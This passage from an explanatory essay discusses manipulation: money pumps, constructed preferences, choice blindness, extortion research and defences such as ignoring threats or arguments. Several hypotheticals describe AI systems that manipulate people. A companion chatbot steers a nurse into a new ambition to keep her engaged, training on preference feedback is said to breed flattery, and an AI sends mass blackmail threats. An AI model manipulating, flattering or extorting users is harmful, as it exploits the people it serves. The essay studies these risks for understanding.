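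The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money in 1979 and still found a reversal rate of about 70%. But when Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed existing data in *Preference Reversals*, they found that choices and prices agree better when the payment scheme rewards people for stating their true price. Under those conditions, a model of stable preferences plus random error fitted the data as well as any model could. If that is right, some reversals are random errors, and a trader can't rely on them to be profitable every time.

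Later research found that people are quite consistent within each task, whether choosing or setting prices, and that most reversals come from the difference between the tasks rather than from cycles in people's choices. So the trader has to keep switching between asking customers to choose and asking them to set prices, and has little to exploit if a customer only ever chooses. The pattern may arise because people partly form their preferences while answering.

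Practice also makes people more consistent. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) reported that reversals declined when inconsistent answers cost people money. In an auction experiment with immediate feedback, people reversed their preferences in the first round, but after five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices. The effect was weaker when people set prices alone. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren later found that people who had learned consistency in one market also became more consistent in a separate set of choices where nobody was exploiting them.

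Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that part of the evidence that such anomalies fade comes from experiments in which someone uses a series of trades to take money from participants with inconsistent preferences. Those participants may only have learned to avoid an obvious loss, without getting clearer about what they wanted.

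A money pump is a poor long-term business because the loss is certain, immediate and easy to see, so its victims learn to stop. A manipulator can avoid this by hiding the loss or by exploiting each person only once. For example, a fraudster who sends a false invoice to five hundred clerks doesn't need any of them to pay twice.

### What inconsistency costs at the supermarket

Economists have also estimated how much a trader could make from people's everyday inconsistencies. Suppose that in January coffee costs €3 a packet and tea €2, and a shopper buys six packets of coffee and four of tea for €26. In February the prices are reversed, and she buys four packets of coffee and six of tea, again for €26. Each month, she could have bought the other month's basket for €24. Her choice in January showed that she preferred the January basket to the February one, and her choice in February showed the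 opposite.

If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket in the month when it cost €24 and sell it to her for €26 in the month when she wanted it. He would make €4 for every €52 she spent, or about 8%. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum) calls this percentage the money pump index. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) also defends the amount a trader could extract as a useful measure of how far someone departs from maximising a stable utility function.

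Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households in an American city, using two years of supermarket scanner records. Of these, 396 made inconsistent purchases, but the typical inconsistency was worth only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household spending the average of $213 a month. Scores were higher among households that were older, poorer, less educated or smaller.

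Even these figures may exaggerate how irrational the shoppers were. The records gave shelf prices, which were sometimes higher than what shoppers with coupons paid. When the researchers allowed for errors of that size, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was perfectly rational, although their test was biased towards that result. They also stress that the trader is fictional. A real one would have to predict which basket each household would want, store the groceries and persuade people to buy from him.

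The researchers also simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among products at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households made inconsistent purchases, far fewer than among the real households. Random behaviour can look almost perfectly consistent by this measure because someone who spends a random share of her budget on coffee still tends to buy less coffee when the price goes up, much as a sensible shopper would.

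### Competition among sellers

A trader can run a money pump only if nobody else offers the victim a better deal. The economist David Laibson gives an example in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018). A woman has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Each day, she values enjoyment on any later day half as much as enjoyment that day. So today she cares equally about tomorrow and the day after, and she wrongly expects to feel the same way tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she will care twice as much about that day as about the next.

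| Food on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader first sells her an even split between the last two days, then sells her an uneven one, and keeps some food each time. She ends up with less on all three days. If traders compete, they have to offer better prices, and she ends up where she started. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves more generally that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she began with. The proof covers many kinds of inconsistency over time, including mistaken beliefs about one's own future behaviour.

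The woman could also have protected herself by knowing that her preferences would change, since she is exploitable largely because she expects them not to. Laibson shows that the single trader can't take anything from someone who predicts her own behaviour correctly. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading has costs, such pumps are plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later.

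Competition doesn't prevent every bad outcome. If the woman starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competitive trading again leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. Laibson calculates that this makes her worse off by her own standards on each of the three days, although nobody has pumped her, since she has more on the first day. Rival sellers may also prefer to leave customers ignorant. Laibson gives the example of a $29.99 printer that would need about $2,400 of ink over four years of heavy use, and cites a survey in which only 3% of buyers knew the price of ink per page when they bought their printers. An honest competitor gains little by explaining the cost of ink, because customers who understand it can buy the cheap printer and print less.

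The theorem gives little reassurance when a manipulator has cut someone off from other offers. Romance fraudsters try to stop their victims from talking to friends or banks. A person who asks one AI system for advice on every purchase may be similarly cut off, even if nobody planned it, unless she sometimes checks its advice elsewhere.

### Exploiting a perfectly coherent person

A false belief can harm even someone with coherent preferences, as with the swapped bottle labels, and how much it costs her can depend on who is selling. In another of Laibson's examples, a customer thinks eating an apple will save her life, so she values an apple at $10 million. In a competitive market she still pays the ordinary price. If she believes that only apples from Laibson's farm will work, he can charge her nearly $10 million. Her preferences may be coherent in both cases.

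A manipulator can create false beliefs without lying. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a fund manager is skilled. Skilled managers pick winning shares 60% of the time and unskilled ones 50% of the time. The manager has made 100 picks, of which 50 won, and shows her ten of the winners. If she takes them for a fair sample, each one multiplies the odds that he is skilled by 1.2, and all ten raise her estimate to 86%. She has applied the rules of probability correctly, but to selected evidence. Coherence alone doesn't protect her; she also needs to be suspicious enough to ask how he chose the ten.

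In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how someone can influence a perfectly rational person by choosing which evidence to produce, even if that person knows how the evidence came about. Suppose a factory manager will buy a machine only if it is at least 50% likely to be reliable, and only 30% of such machines are. Without more evidence, she never buys. The seller designs a test that every reliable machine passes, along with three in seven of the unreliable ones. Overall, 60% of machines pass, and half of those are reliable. So the manager now buys 60% of the time, even though she knows how the test works. The seller has steered her without exploiting her, because at 50% she is indifferent between buying and not buying, so she is no worse off on average.

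Expected utility maximisers are also vulnerable to very large promises. In a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for €10 and promises to return tomorrow with something worth €10¹⁷ to his victim. She thinks there is only a one in 10¹⁵ chance that he is telling the truth. The expected value of paying is still €100 (10¹⁷ divided by 10¹⁵), so an expected utility maximiser hands over the money. If she replies that the chance is one in 10²⁰, he can raise his promise to €10²².

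She is safe if there is a limit to how much she values anything. If nothing could be worth more than €10¹² to her, a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of it is worth at most a tenth of a cent. She is also safe if her estimate of his honesty falls at least as fast as his promises grow. But the axioms don't require either defence. Continuity does rule out valuing a prize infinitely. Someone who did so would pay any finite sum for the slightest chance of the prize, an attitude Gustafsson calls "fanatic", and he describes a trader who profits from it at almost no risk. But the mugger only needs her to place an enormous finite value on a prize, and she can do that without breaking any of the four axioms. Most people would refuse to pay him, though many couldn't say what is wrong with his arithmetic.

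### Inconsistency without a pattern

A manipulator can exploit inconsistent preferences even when the inconsistency is pure noise. For example, a trader could keep offering someone a worthless swap for 1 euro without knowing anything about what that person wants. In the logistic example used earlier, a noisy person who was firmly against an option still took it 27% of the time, while a consistent person took it 0.7% of the time. At those rates, after 100 offers the noisy person would have lost about 27 euros and the consistent person less than 1 euro.

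The random shoppers in the supermarket simulation were hard to exploit because they faced posted prices, had a fixed budget, and received no offers. Random choices become expensive when someone else controls the offers and can easily repeat them. A real customer would probably walk away long before the hundredth offer, but a website can repeat a request on every visit.

Inconsistent preferences therefore increase how much a patient trader could take from someone. How much a trader actually takes depends more on whether the person can see the loss, remember the last offer and find another seller. Those things would also help someone with perfectly consistent preferences, who can still lose everything to a trader who carefully selects which facts to show them.

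## What does manipulation mean if people have no stable preferences?

People often have no settled preference until someone asks for one, so manipulation can't simply mean moving them away from what they really want. Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while choosing or answering, instead of recalling it from a stored ranking. A manipulator can learn less about constructed preferences in advance but has more opportunity to influence them as they form. Manipulation is also harder to define when preferences are constructed, although some influence is plainly manipulative whatever the person wanted beforehand.

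### Prices from a social security number

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in the 1990s that people build many of their preferences on the spot. This would explain a pattern he and Sarah Lichtenstein had found earlier, in which people chose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. Neither the choice nor the price has to be the person's true valuation, because people may have no stored value to report.

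In the best-known demonstration, published in 2003 as *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

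Although the digits have nothing to do with the value of a keyboard, students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for it, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the others.

Their prices still followed a sensible order. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, for example. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. Suppose someone might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to $25 for the ordinary bottle, she will offer more than $25 for the rare one. If she remembered all her choices and kept later ones consistent with them, she would never have the cyclic preferences that a money pump needs, even though chance had set her prices.

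Another of their experiments used an unpleasant sound, which has no market price. After hearing a 30-second high-pitched scream, some people considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others considered 50 cents. They then named the payment they would need to hear more of it. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 for those who had considered 10 cents. Everyone had just heard the sound, so the gap can't be explained by people not knowing what it was like.

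The size of these effects is uncertain, and a threefold difference in price is probably not typical. Each fifth of the business students contained only about eleven people. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of this kind on the prices people put on ordinary goods. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the sound experiment and found a much smaller effect.

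In some cases people may not even know whether they like something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three experiments in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample. The title refers to Mark Twain's novel, in which Tom gets his friends to pay him for the privilege of whitewashing a fence.

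### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also lose track of a choice they have just made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

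Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported only afterwards. They noticed no more swaps when the two faces looked very different. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

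Later experiments confirmed that people miss many swaps, but the detection rate varies widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. Participants in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* detected 40.5% of changes to their own ratings. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* pointed out about 10% of changes at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed.

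That last gap suggests that people may notice a swap and keep quiet about it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring the pupils of 64 people, since pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person said anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is mostly a reluctance to report. Their evidence is weaker for swaps that people never reported, because only 11 participants in the first experiment provided data on these. Wider pupils could also mean that a person sensed something odd without knowing what it was. The explanation may not matter to a manipulator, because a person who notices the swap but says nothing still ends up with a photograph they didn't choose.

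If a false answer changes what people later believe, it is less likely that they noticed the switch and just kept quiet. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked Swedish volunteers how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning schools to national control. Participants marked their answers on a tablet, on a line from 0 to 100. The software secretly moved two answers to the opposite side of the line, and the experimenter then went over four answers with each participant, including those two. In both experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants corrected about half of the false answers and accepted the rest as their own.

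They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The table shows how many answers were on the opposite side from the original.

| Type of answer | Minutes later (first / second experiment) | A week later (first / second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
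| Not altered | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

The first row overstates the effect of the false answers, because the people who accepted them were less confident to begin with and their views might have drifted more anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with all the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, the deception moved answers by 12 to 13 points within minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week.

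Half of the participants also had to give reasons for each answer. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who argued for it moved about 10 points further than those who only read it aloud. People with strong, confident views corrected more of the false answers, as did people who scored well on a short test of careful reasoning. Interest in politics made no difference. The effect may fade sooner in other areas. Strandberg and colleagues cite *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), which found that swaps changed people's preferences among faces at first, but not a week later.

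### What a manipulator loses and gains

These experiments support part of the case for human resistance. Harari warns of a system that knows people better than they know themselves, but if a student puts no stable price on a keyboard, a system couldn't find one in her records, however much data it had.

However, the experimenters only had to ask the first question or keep the record of answers. They didn't need to know what anyone wanted. An AI assistant that remembers old conversations is in a similar position. It could tell a user that she favoured a policy last month, ask her why, and let her persuade herself. Coherent arbitrariness would then help the manipulator, because people try to make their later answers fit their earlier ones.

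Constructed preferences can be changed only to a degree. The students' numbers changed what they offered for a keyboard but hardly ever made them value it below a trackball. A false record works least well on firmly held views, which are often the ones a manipulator would most like to change.

### Goals without a utility function

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein describes humans as a "hot mess", whose goals change over time and often undermine one another. He asked eleven scientists he knew to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some scientists ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters disagreed a good deal about coherence, so the survey is only weak evidence that greater intelligence generally goes with less coherence. But his description of humans fits the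 experiments above.

If people are a hot mess, no single utility function describes everything they do, so no single scale can measure how far a manipulator has moved someone from what she wants. But that doesn't mean she has no goals, or that nobody can wrong her by interfering with them. A nurse may want more time at home but volunteer for extra shifts, and regret whichever she chooses. She can still plan her week, keep her promises and resent being lied to. Sohl-Dickstein allows that an agent can become more effective while becoming less coherent, if its abilities grow faster than its coherence falls.

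### Whose preferences count?

Suppose Nadia, a contented nurse, talks to a companion chatbot every evening. Over a year, it praises her stories about the ward, suggests she write them down, and mentions novels more and more often. She starts to want to be a novelist, gives up nursing, and says she has never been happier. The chatbot's company trained it to keep people talking, and aspiring novelists talk to it a lot.

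To decide whether the chatbot moved Nadia away from what she wanted, someone has to choose a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Designers usually model a person's preferences as one fixed scale of reward. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate scale for each state of mind the person could be in, and let the AI's actions move the person between states. The designer then has to choose which state's scale to use to score each outcome.

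An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that under Nadia's original preferences, a year of nursing is worth 6 points and a year of writing 2, while under her new preferences, nursing is worth 1 and writing 9. The chatbot can either leave her alone for five years or push her into writing immediately, in which case her preferences change after the first year.

| Preferences that score the five years | Leave her alone | Push her into writing |
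|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Those she has in each year | 30 | 38 |
| Those she has at the end | 30 | 45 |

A system that maximises either of the last two scores will give her the ambition, even if it intends no harm, because making her easier to please raises its score.

Having the system plan less far ahead can remove this incentive. Scored year by year, pushing her earns 11 points over two years, while leaving her alone earns 12. Pushing her gives the higher total only when the third year is included. But Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons create other problems. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a system with a short horizon has more reason to use it.

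### Her earlier preferences

If Nadia's original preferences are the baseline, the chatbot led her astray. Many people would suspect this, but by the same test, a good teacher who gave her an unexpected love of literature also led her astray. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy thinking. If it keeps serving those wishes, it will encourage the thinking he came to therapy to change.

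Following a person's earlier preferences can even mean making a change that the person will hate. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

A further difficulty, given the evidence on constructed preferences, is that Nadia may have had no view about becoming a novelist before she used the chatbot. If someone had asked her, her answer might have depended on whether they had just asked about her worst shift or her favourite patient.

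One could instead compare Nadia with the person she would have become without the chatbot, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. This allows for the ways she would have changed anyway. But nobody can observe how her year would have gone without the chatbot, and an advertiser or a domineering friend might have manipulated her instead.

### Her later endorsement

Judged by Nadia's present preferences, the chatbot did nothing wrong, but successful manipulation also leaves people approving of the result. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe them. A system that judged its actions by Bob's final preferences would have reason to convert him as soon as possible.

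Choice blindness further weakens such verdicts as evidence. Nadia may explain fluently why she was always meant to write, but Strandberg's participants gave reasons for political opinions they had just rejected, and giving those reasons made their opinions change more.

Companies already train chatbots on after-the-fact judgments, by showing people pairs of answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles scoring by final preferences, and that it may explain why chatbots flatter people. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave 50 online workers the same task and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers failed to report 91% of these swaps. Nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work, so this isn't an error rate for real training data. More worryingly for ordinary training, the workers agreed with the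 labels in an existing training set only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A stricter test would be to ask Nadia again after she had learned how the company trained the chatbot and spent a few months without it. If she still wanted to write, that would be much better evidence that the ambition was now her own. But it wouldn't show that the chatbot had treated her fairly. Someone who lies to get a friend to a job interview has still tricked him, even if the friend ends up loving the job.

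### What she would want if she thought clearly

Another baseline is what Nadia would choose with full information, sound reasoning and perfect self-control. Many economists who study biases use something like this to decide what is good for people. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that it treats each person as an inner rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They argued that psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists, or that people would have consistent preferences if their errors were removed.

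Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and fruit when the fruit is. She may not have made any mistake in reasoning. She may just be more tempted by whatever she sees first, and better logic won't reveal which she truly prefers. Similarly, the student who offered $56 for a keyboard may have had no true price for the social security number to distort.

Even if Nadia does have an inner rational agent, nobody could identify its preferences from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting a person into two parts: a set of preferences, and a "planner" that turns preferences into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For any pattern of behaviour and any preferences at all, some planner connects the two. Nadia's behaviour fits all of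 these descriptions:

- She wants to write and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid writing and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions regardless.

More observation won't help, because the descriptions make the same predictions about everything she will ever do. Her own account of herself won't help either, since speaking is also behaviour.

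Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to break such ties, doesn't work here. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so a description in which Nadia wants to write is about as simple as one in which she wants to avoid it. The absurd descriptions are also among the shortest possible, given a reasonable way of measuring length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible description should be much longer because it would have to specify each of Nadia's biases and its strength.

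People often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation, such as, perhaps, that nobody consistently works towards what they hate. Evidence about how someone reaches a decision may also reveal their motives. A poker player who calls a bet could be trying to win money, or to lose it to an opponent she wants to flatter. If she worked out the odds from the cards and called because she expected to win, she was probably playing for money.

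Their paper applies the proof to manipulation. Nadia may always have preferred to pursue nursing until a chatbot intervened and writing after that, in which case the chatbot served her well. Or she may simply have preferred nursing, in which case the chatbot overrode her preference. Both accounts fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour satisfies those preferences badly. But this definition only works once someone has decided what her preferences are. It also has no neutral starting point, so an AI that fails to make her more rational counts as overriding her.

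An AI that serves idealised preferences may also have a reason to control people. If Nadia pursues her true goals badly, the AI can serve them better by deciding what she does. Even slight doubt about her goals can give it a reason to override her. Suppose that leaving her alone scores 50, and that the AI could instead give her an ambition that is very easy to satisfy. It thinks there is a 1% chance that this ambition would count as a genuine preference, scoring 100, and a 99% chance that it wouldn't, scoring 49.8. The average is about 50.3, so the AI should instil the ambition even though it is almost sure that this overrides her.

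### How the change came about

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or forbids nearly everything. Their most cautious proposal lets an AI act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. Under Nadia's original preferences, the change scores 10 and leaving her alone scores 30, so the chatbot would have to leave her alone. It would also have to withhold a change that would do her a lot of good if her present self disliked the idea. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

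One reason may be that people also judge how a change came about, which a score for outcomes captures only indirectly. This fits the accounts of manipulation as trickery or pressure, and it doesn't require people to have a stable ranking. Strandberg's software showed people answers they hadn't given as if they were their own. This was manipulative even towards someone with no settled opinion about schools, because it worked by giving her a false belief about herself.

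On this baseline, whether Nadia's chatbot manipulated her depends on what it said and why. If it praised her writing whatever the quality, left out how little most novelists earn, and kept returning to the subject because this kept her talking, it manipulated her, and her happiness doesn't change that. If it gave her an honest opinion of her stories, explained the risks and dropped the subject when she asked, it persuaded her, even though she had never thought of writing before.

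No way of asking people what they want is neutral, because any wording may influence a preference that is still forming. But a doctor who has to mention either survival or death first can mention both, and can tell the patient that the order may affect her. A manipulator chooses the wording for its effect and depends on the patient not finding out.

The test is harder to apply to a program, because some definitions require a manipulator to act deliberately and a chatbot may not intend anything. Its training can play a role similar to intent, as it did for the adversary in the trust game. An auditor could therefore test copies of Nadia's chatbot on simulated users who differ in talent and in whether taking up writing would make them talk to it more or less. If the chatbot encouraged only those who would talk to it more, regardless of talent, the auditor would have good evidence of manipulation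 without knowing what Nadia really wanted.

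## Can being unreasonable or random defeat a manipulator?

Being unreasonable or random can defeat only a manipulator who relies on a particular method. People who ignore threats are hard to extort, people who ignore arguments are hard to persuade with them, and nobody can reliably predict the choices of someone who decides by tossing a coin. But each defence has drawbacks and leaves the person open to other methods.

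### Ignoring threats

Parfit (1984) gives the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons*. An armed man breaks into a house and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless the owner opens his safe and hands over the gold in it within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the owner complies, the man may still kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car, but if the owner refuses, the man may shoot one child to show that he is serious. So the owner swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He says he loves his children and therefore asks the man to kill them, and when the man tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer affect what the owner does, so the man can only run away.

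Parfit named the case after the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) argues that being obviously rational can be a disadvantage, because a threat works only on someone who can hear it, understand it and comply. A person could escape extortion by drugging his brain, but he could also move somewhere remote, have a court freeze his assets or break the hand he signs cheques with.

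Most of these defences don't require anyone to think irrationally, and laws can have the same effect. Schelling mentions that English law once treated paying off coastal pirates as a serious crime. The secret ballot also protects voters from intimidation, because they can't prove how they voted. But a briber can still promise to pay voters if the right candidate wins, as Schelling points out in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*.

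A simple sum shows when a threat is worth making. Suppose the threatener gains 100 if the victim gives in and loses 50 if the victim refuses, because carrying out the threat is costly. If p is the chance that the victim gives in, the average value of making the threat is:

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

The threatener's expected gain is positive only if p, the probability that the victim gives in, is more than one third. The victim therefore doesn't need to be completely immune to threats. If the threatener's estimate of p falls from 50% to 30%, an expected gain of 25 becomes an expected loss of 5.

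Being unreasonable or random is a much weaker defence when the manipulator loses little from a failed threat. If a successful threat gains it 100 and a failed one loses it 1, it gains on average by threatening whenever the chance that the target gives in is above 1 in 101. An AI that emailed blackmail threats to thousands of strangers might lose almost nothing when someone ignored it, so it could profit even if 98% of them did.

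A politician's reputation for never giving in won't deter a blackmailer who would happily sell her secret to a newspaper, because he loses nothing when she refuses. Parfit calls this kind of demand a warning, since punishing a refusal would hurt only the victim. He calls a demand a threat if punishing a refusal would hurt both sides.

The threatener also has to know that the victim will refuse. In another of Parfit's stories, two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The worker turns himself into someone who visibly ignores all threats, which should end his slavery. But one day the bomb's owner forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the worker gives him a coconut. The worker refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the worker to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational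 to ignore this threat.

A threatener can use irrationality too. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, notes that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. He lists ways to make them believable, including binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational. A program might be better than a person at binding itself, if victims could check that it carried out its threats automatically.

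### Holding out against an extortionate program

Researchers have tested whether people resist a milder kind of extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately decide whether to cooperate. In one common version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies for this game. An extortionate program cooperates just often enough that the other player earns most by always cooperating, but the program earns more. Against one such program, a person who always cooperates earns about 1.9 points a round while the program earns 3.7. If the person never cooperates, both earn 1 point. Refusing to cooperate therefore lowers the person's score by about 0.9 points a round and the program's by about three times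 as much.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds for real money against opponents they didn't know were programs. The students cooperated 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% of the time with generous ones, which never try to earn more than the other player. As a result, the generous programs earned at least 18% more than the extortionate ones. More than half of the students said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

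That resistance weakened when people knew they were playing a machine and had long enough to learn how it behaved. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested 256 students. Among those who knew they faced a program and played 500 rounds, cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. The extortionate program earned 30% more than the generous one. In shorter games, or when students didn't know they faced a program, extortion did no better than generosity.

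Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. If so, an AI that people regard as mere software might extort more from them than a human could. Many of the students were acting sensibly, since cooperating was the best way to earn money from a program that would never change.

Holding out makes more sense against an opponent that learns. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) showed mathematically that some "unbending" strategies eventually lead an extortioner to offer a fair split, if the extortioner adjusts its behaviour to maximise its own earnings.

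### Ignoring arguments

People can also protect themselves by refusing to accept arguments, even ones they can't fault. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, reposted from an older essay) defends this habit. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to those, and so on. This stopped only when he read other cranks who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors.

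Alexander calls this epistemic learned helplessness. He mostly limits it to subjects he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks most people are right to apply it more widely, because politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking partners could otherwise argue them into anything.

He also argues that probability theory supports him. Suppose 5% of the strange claims a beginner hears are true, and skilled advocates can convince her of 90% of the claims, true or false. After she hears a convincing case, the chance that the claim is true is still 5%. If she were an expert who still found 90% of the true claims convincing but only 10% of the false ones, a convincing claim would have about a 32% chance of being true. So it makes sense for an expert to listen to arguments that a beginner should ignore.

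By the same reasoning, the defence makes more sense the more capable the persuader is. If an AI could argue equally well for anything, its arguments would not be evidence, as Armstrong's test for overwhelming persuasion implies. Many people already treat some arguments this way. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, but has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

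Phil Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, suggests how a whole culture develops such resistance. He argues that people who grow up with a religion learn which of its commands they can quietly ignore, while new converts may try to follow all of them. He compares these blind spots to antibodies because they let people hold a dangerous idea without acting on it. Someone who learns to reason consistently may lose the blind spots while still holding the idea.

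*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* states that anyone who believes P, and becomes convinced that P implies Q, has to believe Q. A manipulator can use this without changing the person's original belief. If a bank clerk sincerely believes that customers come first, a fraudster can argue that she should therefore skip the security check for a customer in a hurry. If she has a vague feeling that the principle doesn't extend that far, she is safer than a colleague who follows the argument to its conclusion.

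Goetz's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and one commenter on his post pointed out that converts may be zealous because only zealous people convert. One of his own examples also shows how harmful the blind spots he credits with protecting people can be. Americans long professed that all people were equal while keeping slaves, because their blind spots stopped them from reaching the conclusion they should have reached.

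Ignoring arguments always carries the risk of rejecting true claims. In the earlier example, fifty of every thousand strange claims are true, and the woman rejects those along with the rest. Alexander accepts this drawback. He says that people without learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or fall for quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

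Someone who gives up on arguments and believes only professors still depends on other people's honesty. She is vulnerable to anyone who can deceive the professors or convincingly pretend to be one. Some manipulators also want people to give up on arguments. A company with a dangerous product could respond to evidence of the danger with so many conflicting claims that customers stop trying to judge and keep buying.

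### Getting a cat into its carrier

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski uses Alexander's idea in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words. He says he is very easy to persuade, and recommends considering who is making an argument as well as what they say. If strangers in robes make a seemingly irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, the robes are a reason to doubt it. He is similarly suspicious of arguments that a superintelligent AI will take over the world.

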